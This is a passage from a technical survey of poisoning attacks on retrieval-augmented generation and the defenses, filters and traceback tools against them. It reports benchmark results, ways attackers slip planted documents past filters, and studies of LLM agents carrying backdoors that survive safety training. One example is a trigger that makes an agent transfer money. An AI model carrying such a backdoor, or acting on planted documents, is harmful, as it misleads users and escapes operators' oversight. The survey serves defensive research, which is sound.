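Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each dataset, with ten Google results per question. The certified column gives the share of questions that RobustRAG provably answers correctly, whichever single passage an attacker adds. The short-answer rows use the keyword method.

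| Questions | Model | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Llama-2-7B | 79.0% | 78.0% | 69.0% |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Llama-2-7B | 61.0% | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | GPT-3.5 | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | Llama-2-7B | 57.0% | 56.0% | 31.0% |
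| Natural Questions, short answers | GPT-3.5 | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero. RobustRAG's certified accuracy was far higher on multiple-choice questions, where it can count votes exactly, than on short-answer questions, where the proof covered only about a third of the questions.

Certified accuracy was lower when the attacker could replace any passage instead of pushing out the lowest-ranked one. With Mistral-7B, it dropped from 71% to 59% on multiple-choice questions, and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions with the token-by-token method. It also fell as the attacker planted more passages. On multiple-choice questions, it was above 50% with three of the ten passages planted, but zero with five.

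Against real attacks, RobustRAG did much better than its guarantee. One planted passage that repeated its false claim or command ten times succeeded on up to 97% of questions against ordinary RAG and at most 15% against RobustRAG. For Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions with the keyword method, accuracy under attack was 55%, compared with the certified 31%. Accuracy under the worst possible attack must lie between those two figures.

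Quality fell more on long answers. A language model graded biographies written by GPT-3.5, and the average score was 76.6 out of 100 with ordinary RAG and 59.4 with the keyword method, which reduces each answer to a list of phrases. The token-by-token method's smallest loss was 1.2 points, on Llama-2-7B.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Its ten calls take less than ten times as long because each reads only one passage. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured a slowdown of five to seven times.

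### Questions that need several documents

Isolation hurts accuracy most when no single passage contains the whole answer. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born, with one passage naming the director and another giving that person's birthplace. The model needs both passages to answer, so it should abstain when it reads either one alone.

HotpotQA consists of questions like this. When Quan and colleagues tested three small models without any attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 71–76% to 55–57%. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, it lowered accuracy from 69–78% to 63–67%.

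RobustRAG also protects these questions less well. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 23% to 34% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 6% to 18% of those in Natural Questions. When the model abstains on the unpoisoned passages, few votes remain against the planted one. AuthChain's documents cover every element of a question, so they might often be the only passages that answer it.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each. RobustRAG can also process passages in small groups. On RealtimeQA, groups of three removed a 7-point loss in accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, because one planted passage could then spoil a whole group's answer.

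### ReliabilityRAG and the ranking of documents

Two later defenses first compare the documents, then have the model read together those that agree. In ReliabilityRAG, the model again answers from each document alone. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another and gives that set to the main model.

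If two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. In the library example, replacing three passages left a 4-to-4 tie, which ReliabilityRAG would settle in favor of whichever side had the top-ranked passage.

Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are planted, the chance that any of them gets past the defense shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved documents grows. With a perfect contradiction checker, the defense works whenever fewer than half are planted. If the checker is imperfect, the proof requires its errors to be infrequent and independent. Independence is doubtful, since five texts written from one template would probably fool the checker in the same way. The proof also holds only for large enough sets of documents, so the researchers used simulations for sets of ten, where the defense withstood about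 three planted documents.

ReliabilityRAG also assumes that high ranks are harder to corrupt than low ones. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and Prateek Mittal also worked on, assumes that an attacker can manipulate rankings. A version of ReliabilityRAG for 50 documents samples higher-ranked documents more often, which makes it more vulnerable to a planted document that ranks high. On RealtimeQA, a planted document succeeded about 22% of the time when it ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG did better against a planted document ranked first.

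Trusting the ranking is reasonable for web search, because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation of their results. It makes much less sense for a private document store, where rank usually measures only similarity to the question. PoisonedRAG's texts often rank first by that measure, so ReliabilityRAG would settle ties in their favor.

With no attack, ReliabilityRAG was almost as accurate as ordinary RAG. Using GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, it scored 76% on RealtimeQA, compared with 77% for ordinary RAG and 71% for RobustRAG. Its biographies scored 80.1 out of 100, compared with 81.0 for ordinary RAG and 61.2 for RobustRAG. It added less than half a second per question on small models. However, in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that their version of the contradiction filter rejected 42% of clean documents on other collections.

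Shen and colleagues did not test questions that need several documents. Their system drops any document that isn't enough on its own for the model to answer the question. If the question were where a film's director was born, the system would probably drop both the passage naming the director and the passage giving the director's birthplace before it compared anything.

### RAGSentinel and the majority in vector space

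RAGSentinel compares documents without generating an answer from each one. A separate open model, the encoder, processes the question alone and then the question with each document. The system records how each document changes the encoder's internal vector and subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared subject. It then finds the geometric median of the resulting vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to them. Unlike an average, this point stays near the majority as long as fewer than half the vectors are corrupt. The system removes documents whose vectors are far from the median or from their nearest neighbors, and passes on at most half of the original set.

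The proof assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted, whatever their rank. It also assumes that honest documents cluster together in the encoder's vector space and that planted ones lie far enough away. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will meet this condition. A false closing time that differs from the true one by a single word, for example, might barely change the document's vector. An operator can't check the condition without knowing which documents are planted.

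With one planted document among ten, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time across three models, three question sets and three attacks. With about four planted, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, even though most of the documents were unpoisoned. On HotpotQA without an attack, RAGSentinel scored 61% to 69%, better than RobustRAG's 55% to 57% but below ordinary RAG. It took about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

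| Defense | Planted passages | Ranking | Also assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Too few to overturn the honest answers | Attacker may control it | Enough passages answer the question alone |
| ReliabilityRAG | At most a fifth, or under half with a perfect checker | High ranks are harder to corrupt | The checker's errors are infrequent and independent |
| RAGSentinel | Under half | No assumption | Planted documents stand apart in the encoder's vectors |

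### How well the defense transfers

DPA's proof relies on the idea that one bad item can spoil only one vote, which also works for retrieval. The idea is arguably more practical there, because RobustRAG uses one existing model without retraining. DPA had to train 1,200 classifiers to protect a set of handwritten digits, and nobody is likely to train dozens of large language models on separate parts of the web.

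Voting is as much a defense against evasion as against poisoning. Levine and Feizi adapted DPA from their earlier defense against evasion, which classifies an image many times with most of its pixels hidden, so that a few altered pixels affect only some of the votes. Xiang and colleagues do not cite DPA, and the certified classifiers they use for comparison are defenses against evasion. The success of voting in RAG is therefore only weak evidence that planted documents are a form of poisoning.

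DPA's guarantee depends partly on how it divides the data. Its hash function does not depend on the image the classifiers will later label, so the honest data is spread across all the parts, and five poisoned digit images can change at most 5 of 1,200 votes. A retriever, however, chooses passages to match the question, so an attacker who knows the question can plant five texts and control all five votes when the system retrieves the top five passages.

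Retrieving 50 passages would limit those five texts to a tenth of the votes, but lower-ranked passages are less likely to contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues found that going beyond ten passages helped only a little. The protection depends on how many unpoisoned passages answer the question, and an obscure question may have only one or two. Xiang and colleagues therefore recommend combining RobustRAG with a defense that keeps planted documents out of the top-k. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* gives the example of RAGRank, which includes the authority of a document's source in its retrieval score.

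A majority of unpoisoned passages can also be wrong. If Harwick library changed its Friday hours last week, one new page might give the correct time while seven older ones give the old time, and the old time would win the vote. Reading passages in isolation should weaken CorruptRAG, which plants text containing a warning not to believe the other documents, because the model no longer sees the warning alongside those documents. But a genuine notice that the hours have changed would lose its effect in the same way.

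## Filters for planted documents and the tests behind them

A filter is meant to remove planted documents before the model reads them, whereas voting leaves them in and relies on other documents to outnumber them. Most published filters look for differences between planted and ordinary text. Researchers had already used the same idea to clean training data.

### Cleaning training data

A network with a backdoor has learned to respond strongly to a trigger, so poisoned images often stand out in the network's internal features. To find them, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) computes the direction in which the features of one class vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, 250 corrupted images could make a model misclassify more than 90% of images containing the trigger. Removing the suspicious images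 brought the misclassification rate to within 1% of a clean network's.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's average. The defender splits the last-layer activations of all training examples with one label into two groups. In the road-sign example, the network labels real speed-limit signs by their appearance and doctored stop signs by the sticker, so the two should end up in different groups. K-means returns two groups even when the data is clean, so the defender still has to judge whether either is suspicious.

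Both methods assume that poison looks statistically different from clean data, but an attacker can try to make it look similar. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral defense on sets of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned but had features close to those of clean images. The defense should have flagged about 135 images per set, but in most sets it found no poisoned ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the same problem with clustering when the trigger is as subtle as one altered pixel.

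Each planted document has to match the question and support the false answer, which limits what an attacker can write. Filters for RAG look for traces of these two requirements.

### What the filters measure

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words, it depends on the probability the model gives each word after reading the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(word i | earlier words))

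A perplexity filter discards every text whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, is above some threshold. If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. The filter should catch the jumbled strings that HotFlip produces. Black-box PoisonedRAG texts should be harder to catch, because they only add an ordinary question to a fluent false claim written by a language model. Kumar and Sahaym found that a threshold based on GPT-2 missed every PoisonedRAG text in their Natural Questions test. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexities of clean and planted texts overlapped heavily.

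TrustRAG compares the retrieved documents with one another. PoisonedRAG's five texts support the same answer to the same question and come from the same prompt, so their vectors lie close together. TrustRAG uses k-means to split the retrieved documents into two groups and removes a group that is too tightly packed. It also measures how much wording the documents share, to avoid deleting a group that contains one planted document and several clean ones. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also relies on the resemblance between planted texts.

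In TrustRAG's second stage, the language model generates information about the question without using the retrieved documents, compares this with the remaining documents, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable. The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Planted texts among the five | No defense | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
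| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

A single planted text has nothing to cluster with, so the second stage has to catch it, and that stage depends on what the model learned in training. Even with all five texts planted, the system answered 83% of the questions correctly, and those answers can't have come from the documents. The test therefore gives little evidence about questions whose answers the model never learned, and answering such questions is a major reason to use RAG.

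Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, present RAGuard, which judges each document separately. It retrieves 15 documents instead of 5 to bring in more clean ones, cuts each into two chunks, and checks three things:

- the difference between the chunks' perplexities, because an added question or jumbled string may read very differently from the claim after it
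- the higher of the two perplexities, in case both chunks are odd
- the document's similarity to the question, because the attacker wrote it to match

RAGuard compares each document with 1,000 texts drawn at random from the knowledge base and removes it if any of these scores falls in the most extreme 2.5% of theirs, or 2.5% at each end for the difference. Taken literally, the similarity check would remove almost every retrieved document, since the 15 best matches among 2.7 million texts will nearly always resemble the question more than random texts do. Kumar and Sahaym's version avoids this by setting its thresholds from clean documents that the retriever returned.

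Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions and removed 2.8% of the clean ones, and that the system then answered 99.9% of the target questions correctly. That accuracy is surprisingly high, because Zou and colleagues' system, running a different model, answered only 70% to 83% correctly without any attack.

### The question at the front

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question at the front of every planted text. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym published an audit of how much filters depend on this pattern. Of the 21 published defense evaluations they surveyed, at least 8 used planted texts that contained the question. In another 5, the planted texts could be identified by a different feature, such as repetition or length. In one of these, the planted texts had 119 to 162 words and the clean passages exactly 100, so word count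 alone separated them almost perfectly. Two evaluations had neither problem, and the other 6 did not publish enough detail to tell.

Kumar and Sahaym then took PoisonedRAG's own texts for Natural Questions and deleted only the question from the front of each. In their collection of about 24,000 documents, 93% of the shortened texts still reached the top ten for their target question, so the attacker would have lost little by leaving the question out.

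The filters were compared by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen planted document a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Deleting the question reduced RAGuard's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758 and raised its miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%.

Each cell in the next table shows the share of planted texts that the filter missed, followed by the share of clean documents that it wrongly removed.

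| Filter | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% |
| RAGDefender (also clustering) | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% |
| Search for the exact question | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% |

The filter in the last row mainly checks whether a document contains the question word for word. It isn't a serious defense, yet it did better than RAGuard on both measures on the standard texts. A good score on a benchmark that such a simple check can pass doesn't show that a more elaborate filter has learned anything about false documents.

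The clustering filters worked much better because the five texts still resembled one another without the question. But that resemblance is also a feature of PoisonedRAG that attacks planting a single document lack. In a similar earlier test by Zhou and colleagues, the two stages of TrustRAG together kept the attack's success rate to 11% or less with the question removed, and to 9% or less when the planted texts were deliberately varied.

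A high removal rate can also mean that the filter left the model with no documents to use. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five documents for each of 100 questions. All five were planted for 86 questions, and TrustRAG removed all five for 84 of the 100. This prevents the false answer, but it also lets an attacker stop the system from using its knowledge base.

### Good rankings and bad decisions

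A filter scores documents and removes those above a threshold, and an attack can make that threshold wrong while leaving the ranking mostly intact. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, clean documents score around 0.05, and planted ones score around 0.9. If the attacker rewrites the planted documents so that they score 0.3, they still rank above every clean document and the AUROC is still 1, but the filter removes none of them.

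In Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection, the planted texts were much shorter than the clean abstracts. The researchers padded the planted texts to normal length with meaningless shuffled words. A filter they had trained missed none of the planted texts before padding and 98.6% afterward, although its AUROC was still 0.953. The filter had learned to score short documents as more suspicious, so padding lowered the planted texts' scores. Resetting the threshold to remove 5% of clean documents would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. The same padding raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering stage from 0% to 82.7%.

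Resetting the threshold can't always repair a filter. Without the question, RAGuard would still have missed 79.6% of planted texts with its threshold reset to a 5% false-positive rate, because its ranking had also deteriorated. An operator who sees only AUROC can't tell whether a filter's problem is its threshold or its ranking.

The false-positive rate, the share of clean documents that a filter removes, matters because most documents are clean. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions from five documents each, and an attacker has filled all five places for one question. A filter that catches every planted document and has a 5% false-positive rate removes 5 planted documents and about 250 clean ones. Some of those clean documents will be the only ones retrieved that answer their question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues counted correct texts in the top five for the Natural Questions targets and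 found just one for most questions.

Filters that penalize similarity to the question are especially likely to remove useful documents. Company help pages often have a customer's question as a heading with the answer below it, the same layout as a PoisonedRAG text.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations in the audit report no false-positive rate at the threshold they use. Reported rates vary widely. On Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues found that TrustRAG removed 55.2% of clean documents during a PoisonedRAG attack and 20.5% without one. Kumar and Sahaym measured about 15% on the same dataset during an attack, and 66.5% on financial documents. *GuardRAG* (2026), a paper on a newer filter, reports how many clean documents the filter removes as well as how many planted ones.

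Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge several limits to their audit. They rebuilt seven of the filters from published descriptions, including RAGuard, so its collapse was observed only in their version. Each collection had only 40 test questions and between 21,000 and 34,000 documents, and they used one retriever with no reranker. Only the planted texts for Natural Questions came from an attack's own authors. They also proposed two measurements, based on the length of planted texts and the presence of the question, to predict when a benchmark is too easy. These correctly identified the collections that were too easy but got the direction wrong in 40 of 90 individual comparisons. They don't recommend their own filter because an attacker who tuned documents against it got 97.7% of them through.

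The researchers also did not test whether filters can tell planted texts from legitimate corrections. I think this is the most important gap, because CorruptRAG and similar attacks use planted texts that look like corrections.

### Thirteen attacks and seven defenses

In a 2025 benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested 13 attacks against 7 defenses with the same retriever and model, GPT-4o-mini. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions for some of these attacks and defenses.

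| Attack | No defense | Perplexity | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 60% | 31% | 5% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 94% | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 89% | 90% | 25% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 89% | 26% | 4% |
| Trial-and-error blocker | 59% | 63% | 11% | 0% |

The perplexity filter made almost no difference. TrustRAG did best by far, but the benchmark suited its clustering stage. CorruptRAG is meant to work with one planted document, but the benchmark's retrieval scores are only possible if it planted about five per question.

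TrustRAG also made ordinary answers less accurate. The benchmark's Phantom documents almost never reached the model, so those tests effectively show how the system performs without an attack. Accuracy fell from 99% with no defense to 82% with TrustRAG.

### Three filters in one

*TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) retrieves 50 documents and filters them through three layers, on the idea that an attacker will struggle to pass them all. The first layer computes new vectors for the documents with a different encoder, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second discards any document whose first 20 tokens closely match the question. The third, which is slower and optional, has a language model answer the question from memory, then removes documents that strongly contradict that answer, unless they show signs of a legitimate update.

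TRIS's first two layers reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. Nearly all of the Natural Questions improvement came from the check on the opening words, which alone reduced the rate to 4%. TRIS therefore relied on the same sign of a planted document as the filters in the audit.

Munir and colleagues tested this dependence themselves by paraphrasing the question at the front of each planted text. Almost all the planted texts still reached the top 50 (4.97 out of 5 per question on Natural Questions), and the opening-words check removed practically none of them. The attack succeeded 32% of the time against the first two layers. Adding the third layer reduced the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

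The paper gives no false-positive rate, but its figures allow an estimate. In the paraphrasing test on Natural Questions, the clustering layer removed about 17 of the 50 documents per question. Only about 2.5 of those were planted, so the layer must have removed roughly a third of the clean documents. Losing a third of them probably does less harm than it would in a set of five, since many documents ranked near fiftieth are irrelevant.

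Checking documents against what a model learned in training could also make a system reject recent news. Munir and colleagues tried 10 questions about events after the model's training, and the third layer abstained on all of them and removed none of the 50 clean documents. They have not tested the harder case of a fact that has changed, where the model gives the old answer with high confidence, or attackers who know which encoder TRIS uses.

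### Separating instructions from data

Classifying the attack as "evasion" suggests several defenses that target commands: detecting instructions, training a model to rank its sources of instructions, and marking retrieved text as data.

Detectors can work well on obvious commands. In the TabooRAG tests, a prompt-injection filter almost completely stopped the safety warning that contained an instruction, but had little effect on AuthChain documents, which contain no instructions.

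Models also differ in how readily they follow instructions in documents. Zhang, Xin and colleagues ran their attacks on ten models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted injected instructions best. An instruction to give the false answer succeeded 65% of the time on Claude and 83% to 94% on the others. But Claude was about as vulnerable as the others to CorruptRAG's first version, which presents the false answer as an update. That attack succeeded 85% of the time on Claude and 82% to 91% on the others. The benchmark doesn't show what made Claude more resistant to instructions, so this is only indirect evidence about training models to rank their sources.

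That training still has a long way to go even for commands, since direct instructions nearly always worked on GPT-5.2 in the *DenialRAG* tests.

The false notice about Harwick library passes all of these defenses because it contains no instructions. A detector finds no command in it, a model that ranks its sources has no conflicting instructions to rank, and marking the notice as data is accurate but doesn't reveal that it is false.

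To catch a planted notice that gives the wrong closing time for a library, a detector needs something to compare it with, such as other documents, the model's memory or a record of who supplied it. To spot the error from the notice alone, the detector would already need the correct closing time, and a system that had it would not need to retrieve the notice.

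## Finding and removing planted documents, compared with poisoned weights

When an attack gets past every filter, the first sign may be a user's complaint about a wrong answer. The operator then has to find the cause, a search called traceback, and remove it. Both steps are easier with a planted document than with poisoned training data.

### From a complaint to a document

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first traceback system for RAG. It starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported, for instance through a feedback button. The operator needs read access to the knowledge base, but doesn't need the weights of the retriever or the model.

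RAGForensics retrieves the top-k documents for the question and gives them to a language model one at a time, along with the question and the wrong answer. The model is instructed to judge whether the document pushes toward that answer, ignoring whether the answer is true. The system sets aside the documents the model flags and retrieves again, so lower-ranked documents move up. It stops when it has k documents that the model has not flagged.

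RAGForensics traced 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three question sets. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the legitimate ones. Asking the model which documents it had used missed 19.4% of the texts planted by black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. When the attacker knew about RAGForensics and added the correct answer to the planted texts to disguise them, RAGForensics still missed at most 4.7%.

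Traceback has an advantage over filters that run before the model answers, because it starts from an answer known to be wrong and only has to find the documents that support it. But an outdated page written in good faith can support the same wrong answer, so a flagged document is not proof of an attack.

Some wrong answers come from the model's own training. To identify these, RAGForensics reruns the question without the flagged documents and, if the answer is the same, classifies it as not caused by an attack. The researchers then correct the answer by adding a true text designed to rank highly for the question, a technique much like PoisonedRAG's.

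### Looking past the top five

Suppose an attacker plants seven false notices about Harwick library's closing time and the system retrieves five documents per question. If the operator deletes only the five it retrieves, the other two move up and can cause the same wrong answer. RAGOrigin therefore searches further down the ranking. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (*Who Taught the Lie?*, 2025) designed it to fix several weaknesses of RAGForensics.

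RAGOrigin sorts the documents by similarity to the question and has the model answer from each successive block of k documents. It stops once half the blocks tried so far have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. In the library example, the model would answer nine o'clock from the first block, and probably also from the second, which contains two false notices. If it didn't give that answer from the third or fourth, RAGOrigin would stop with 20 suspects.

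It then gives each suspect u a responsibility score:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the retriever's similarity score. SC measures how well a small language model predicts the question given the document, and GC measures how well it predicts the wrong answer given the document and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then uses K-means to split the suspect documents into two groups and treats the group with the higher average score as planted.

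This works only if the search reaches some clean documents. When limited to the top five documents, RAGOrigin missed 48% of black-box PoisonedRAG's texts and 80% of Phantom's. This is probably because its k-means step always makes two groups, so if all five documents are planted, some of them are still classed as clean.

The table shows results on Natural Questions. "Success afterward" is the attack success rate once the operator has deleted everything the system flagged.

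| Attack | Missed by RAGForensics | Success afterward | Missed by RAGOrigin | Success afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blocker document | 61% | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers think RAGForensics failed on the last three attacks because commands in the planted texts misled the model judging them. RAGOrigin measures probabilities instead of relying on a model's verdict. Even when the researchers wrote commands aimed at RAGOrigin's prompt, it classified at least 99% of texts correctly. Across the five main question sets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts. A case took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-center GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in API fees.

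These results may be too optimistic. Kumar and Sahaym found that both systems had been tested on planted texts containing the target question word for word. In RAGOrigin's data, all 500 planted texts contained it and none of the 9,500 clean texts did. Two of RAGOrigin's three scores are higher for texts closer to the question, so an attacker who left the question out might be harder to trace. The third score is less affected. Used alone against black-box PoisonedRAG, it caught every planted text and wrongly flagged 9% of clean texts. Single-document attacks are another gap, since Lu and colleagues left tests of ToxicRAG against both systems to future work.

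Deleting a whole document can also remove a lot of honest text, for example when an attacker has added one comment to a long Reddit thread. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) therefore tries to trace a wrong answer to the exact characters that caused it, so the operator can keep the rest.

### Tracing before anyone complains

Token influence attribution is a way to find the words in retrieved documents that most affect the model's output. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system called TRACE, which runs before the model answers and doesn't rely on user complaints.

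TRACE calculates how strongly a small change in each token's embedding would affect the probability that the model begins its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It takes the five most influential tokens in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps those that recur across several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each remaining word or phrase as the target output, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens keep recurring. In the library example, "nine" might be influential in all five notices.

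At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks on three small open models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 for RAGForensics. TRACE requires the model's gradients, so an operator who rents access to a closed model can't use it.

TRACE detects agreement between documents, so it can also flag legitimate documents that agree. On 17 questions where at least three legitimate passages supported the right answer, its false alarm rate rose to 39%. It also isn't designed for attacks that plant a single document. Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first check. Since it often reveals the attacker's intended answer, an operator could pass that answer to RAGOrigin without waiting for a user to report it.

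### Finding the cause in a model's weights

On the weights side, the direct way to test a training example is to retrain the model without it and see what changes. Doing this for every example would be far too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g

Here n is the number of training examples, g is the gradient of the suspect example's error, and H describes the curvature of the average error.

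Consider a model with one weight w that predicts y = w · x. Training it to fit four clean pairs (1, 2) and one planted pair (1, −18) as well as possible gives w = −2. For the planted pair, g is −2 + 18 = 16 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the pair would raise w by 16/5 = 3.2. Retraining without the pair raises w by 4. For each clean pair the predicted change is −0.8, so the planted pair stands out even though the formula underestimates its effect.

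In a large network, H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it too. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to find poisoned training data and then unlearn it.

Another method, Poison Forensics, traces bad training data by repeatedly clustering the examples and discarding the clusters that seem harmless. The RAGForensics researchers adapted it to retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, the adapted version found every planted instruction but missed 31.5% of the texts from the black-box PoisonedRAG attack.

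### Removing what a model has learned

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. Some methods continue training on the remaining data, which may erase the effect of the unwanted examples. Others reverse the gradient steps for the unwanted examples or retrain only the last few layers.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025, first posted in 2024). They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real defender would rarely have. No method undid every type of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget, and results varied with the task. They concluded that the methods offered little advantage over retraining.

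Retraining also fails if the defender hasn't found enough of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the effect. But one unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a BadNets backdoor when the defender knew of only a tenth of the manipulated data. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of this method that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

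Later work has not overturned the general finding. *MUBox* (2025) reports that success at removing poison from image classifiers varies widely with the attack and its settings. *Position* (2026) still states that unlearning methods often fail to remove behavior caused by poison.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

An operator who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can try to remove a backdoor with more training, but this may not work. The best-known evidence is the 2024 Sleeper Agents study by Hubinger and co-workers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study as finding that some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training could also make a model better at recognizing its trigger.

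More recently, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, while reinforcement learning generally preserved them. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may therefore inherit a backdoor that survives the company's own training.

Huang and colleagues tried a more deliberate repair on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They first trained in a backdoor that, for example, made the model transfer money whenever a certain range of internet addresses appeared. Then, acting as a defender who didn't know about that backdoor, they trained in a second one and trained it out, hoping this would also remove the first.

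Adding the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the other experiments, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's response. After the researchers removed the second backdoor by training the model to simply complete the user's task, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 tests. This result is much better than Sleeper Agents would suggest, but the experiments used one small model and simple backdoors. The researchers also found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model.

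The researchers could measure their success only because they knew the original trigger. A real defender could run the same repair and still not know whether it had worked, or whether there had been a backdoor at all.

### Two ways to repair one wrong answer

Suppose a visitor complains that Harwick library's chatbot said the library closes at nine on Fridays, when it actually closes at six. The operator turns off retrieval and asks the question again to see whether the error persists. RAGOrigin uses the same check, and in tests it correctly identified 97% of wrong answers that had not come from an attack.

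If the chatbot no longer says nine, the retrieved documents probably caused the wrong answer. RAGOrigin searches a few dozen texts and flags the false notices. A librarian checks these against the real timetable. The operator then removes them from the index and asks the question again in several wordings. The computing takes seconds, so the librarian's check takes most of the time.

If the chatbot still gives nine o'clock as the answer without retrieval, the error is in its weights. Suppose the operator fine-tuned the model on past inquiries and somebody slipped false ones among them. A text search might find examples that mention nine o'clock, but it would not find poison that has no visible connection to its target, like Shafahi and colleagues' altered dog picture. The operator would need influence estimates to find that kind of poison, and would then have to retrain from a copy of the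 model saved before fine-tuning. If the model was already poisoned when the operator got it, the operator probably doesn't have the training data to search.

| | Planted document | Poisoned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at the start | The question, the wrong answer and the retrieved documents | The question and the wrong answer |
| Where to search | Usually a few dozen texts | The whole training set, if the operator has it |
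| Repair | Delete the documents | Retrain, or try unlearning |
| Computing time | About two seconds to trace | From a short fine-tuning run to training the model again |
| Cost | Under a cent in API fees, plus staff time | Up to the full cost of training |
| Final check | Ask the question again | Ask again, though a trigger may remain hidden |

### What deletion leaves behind

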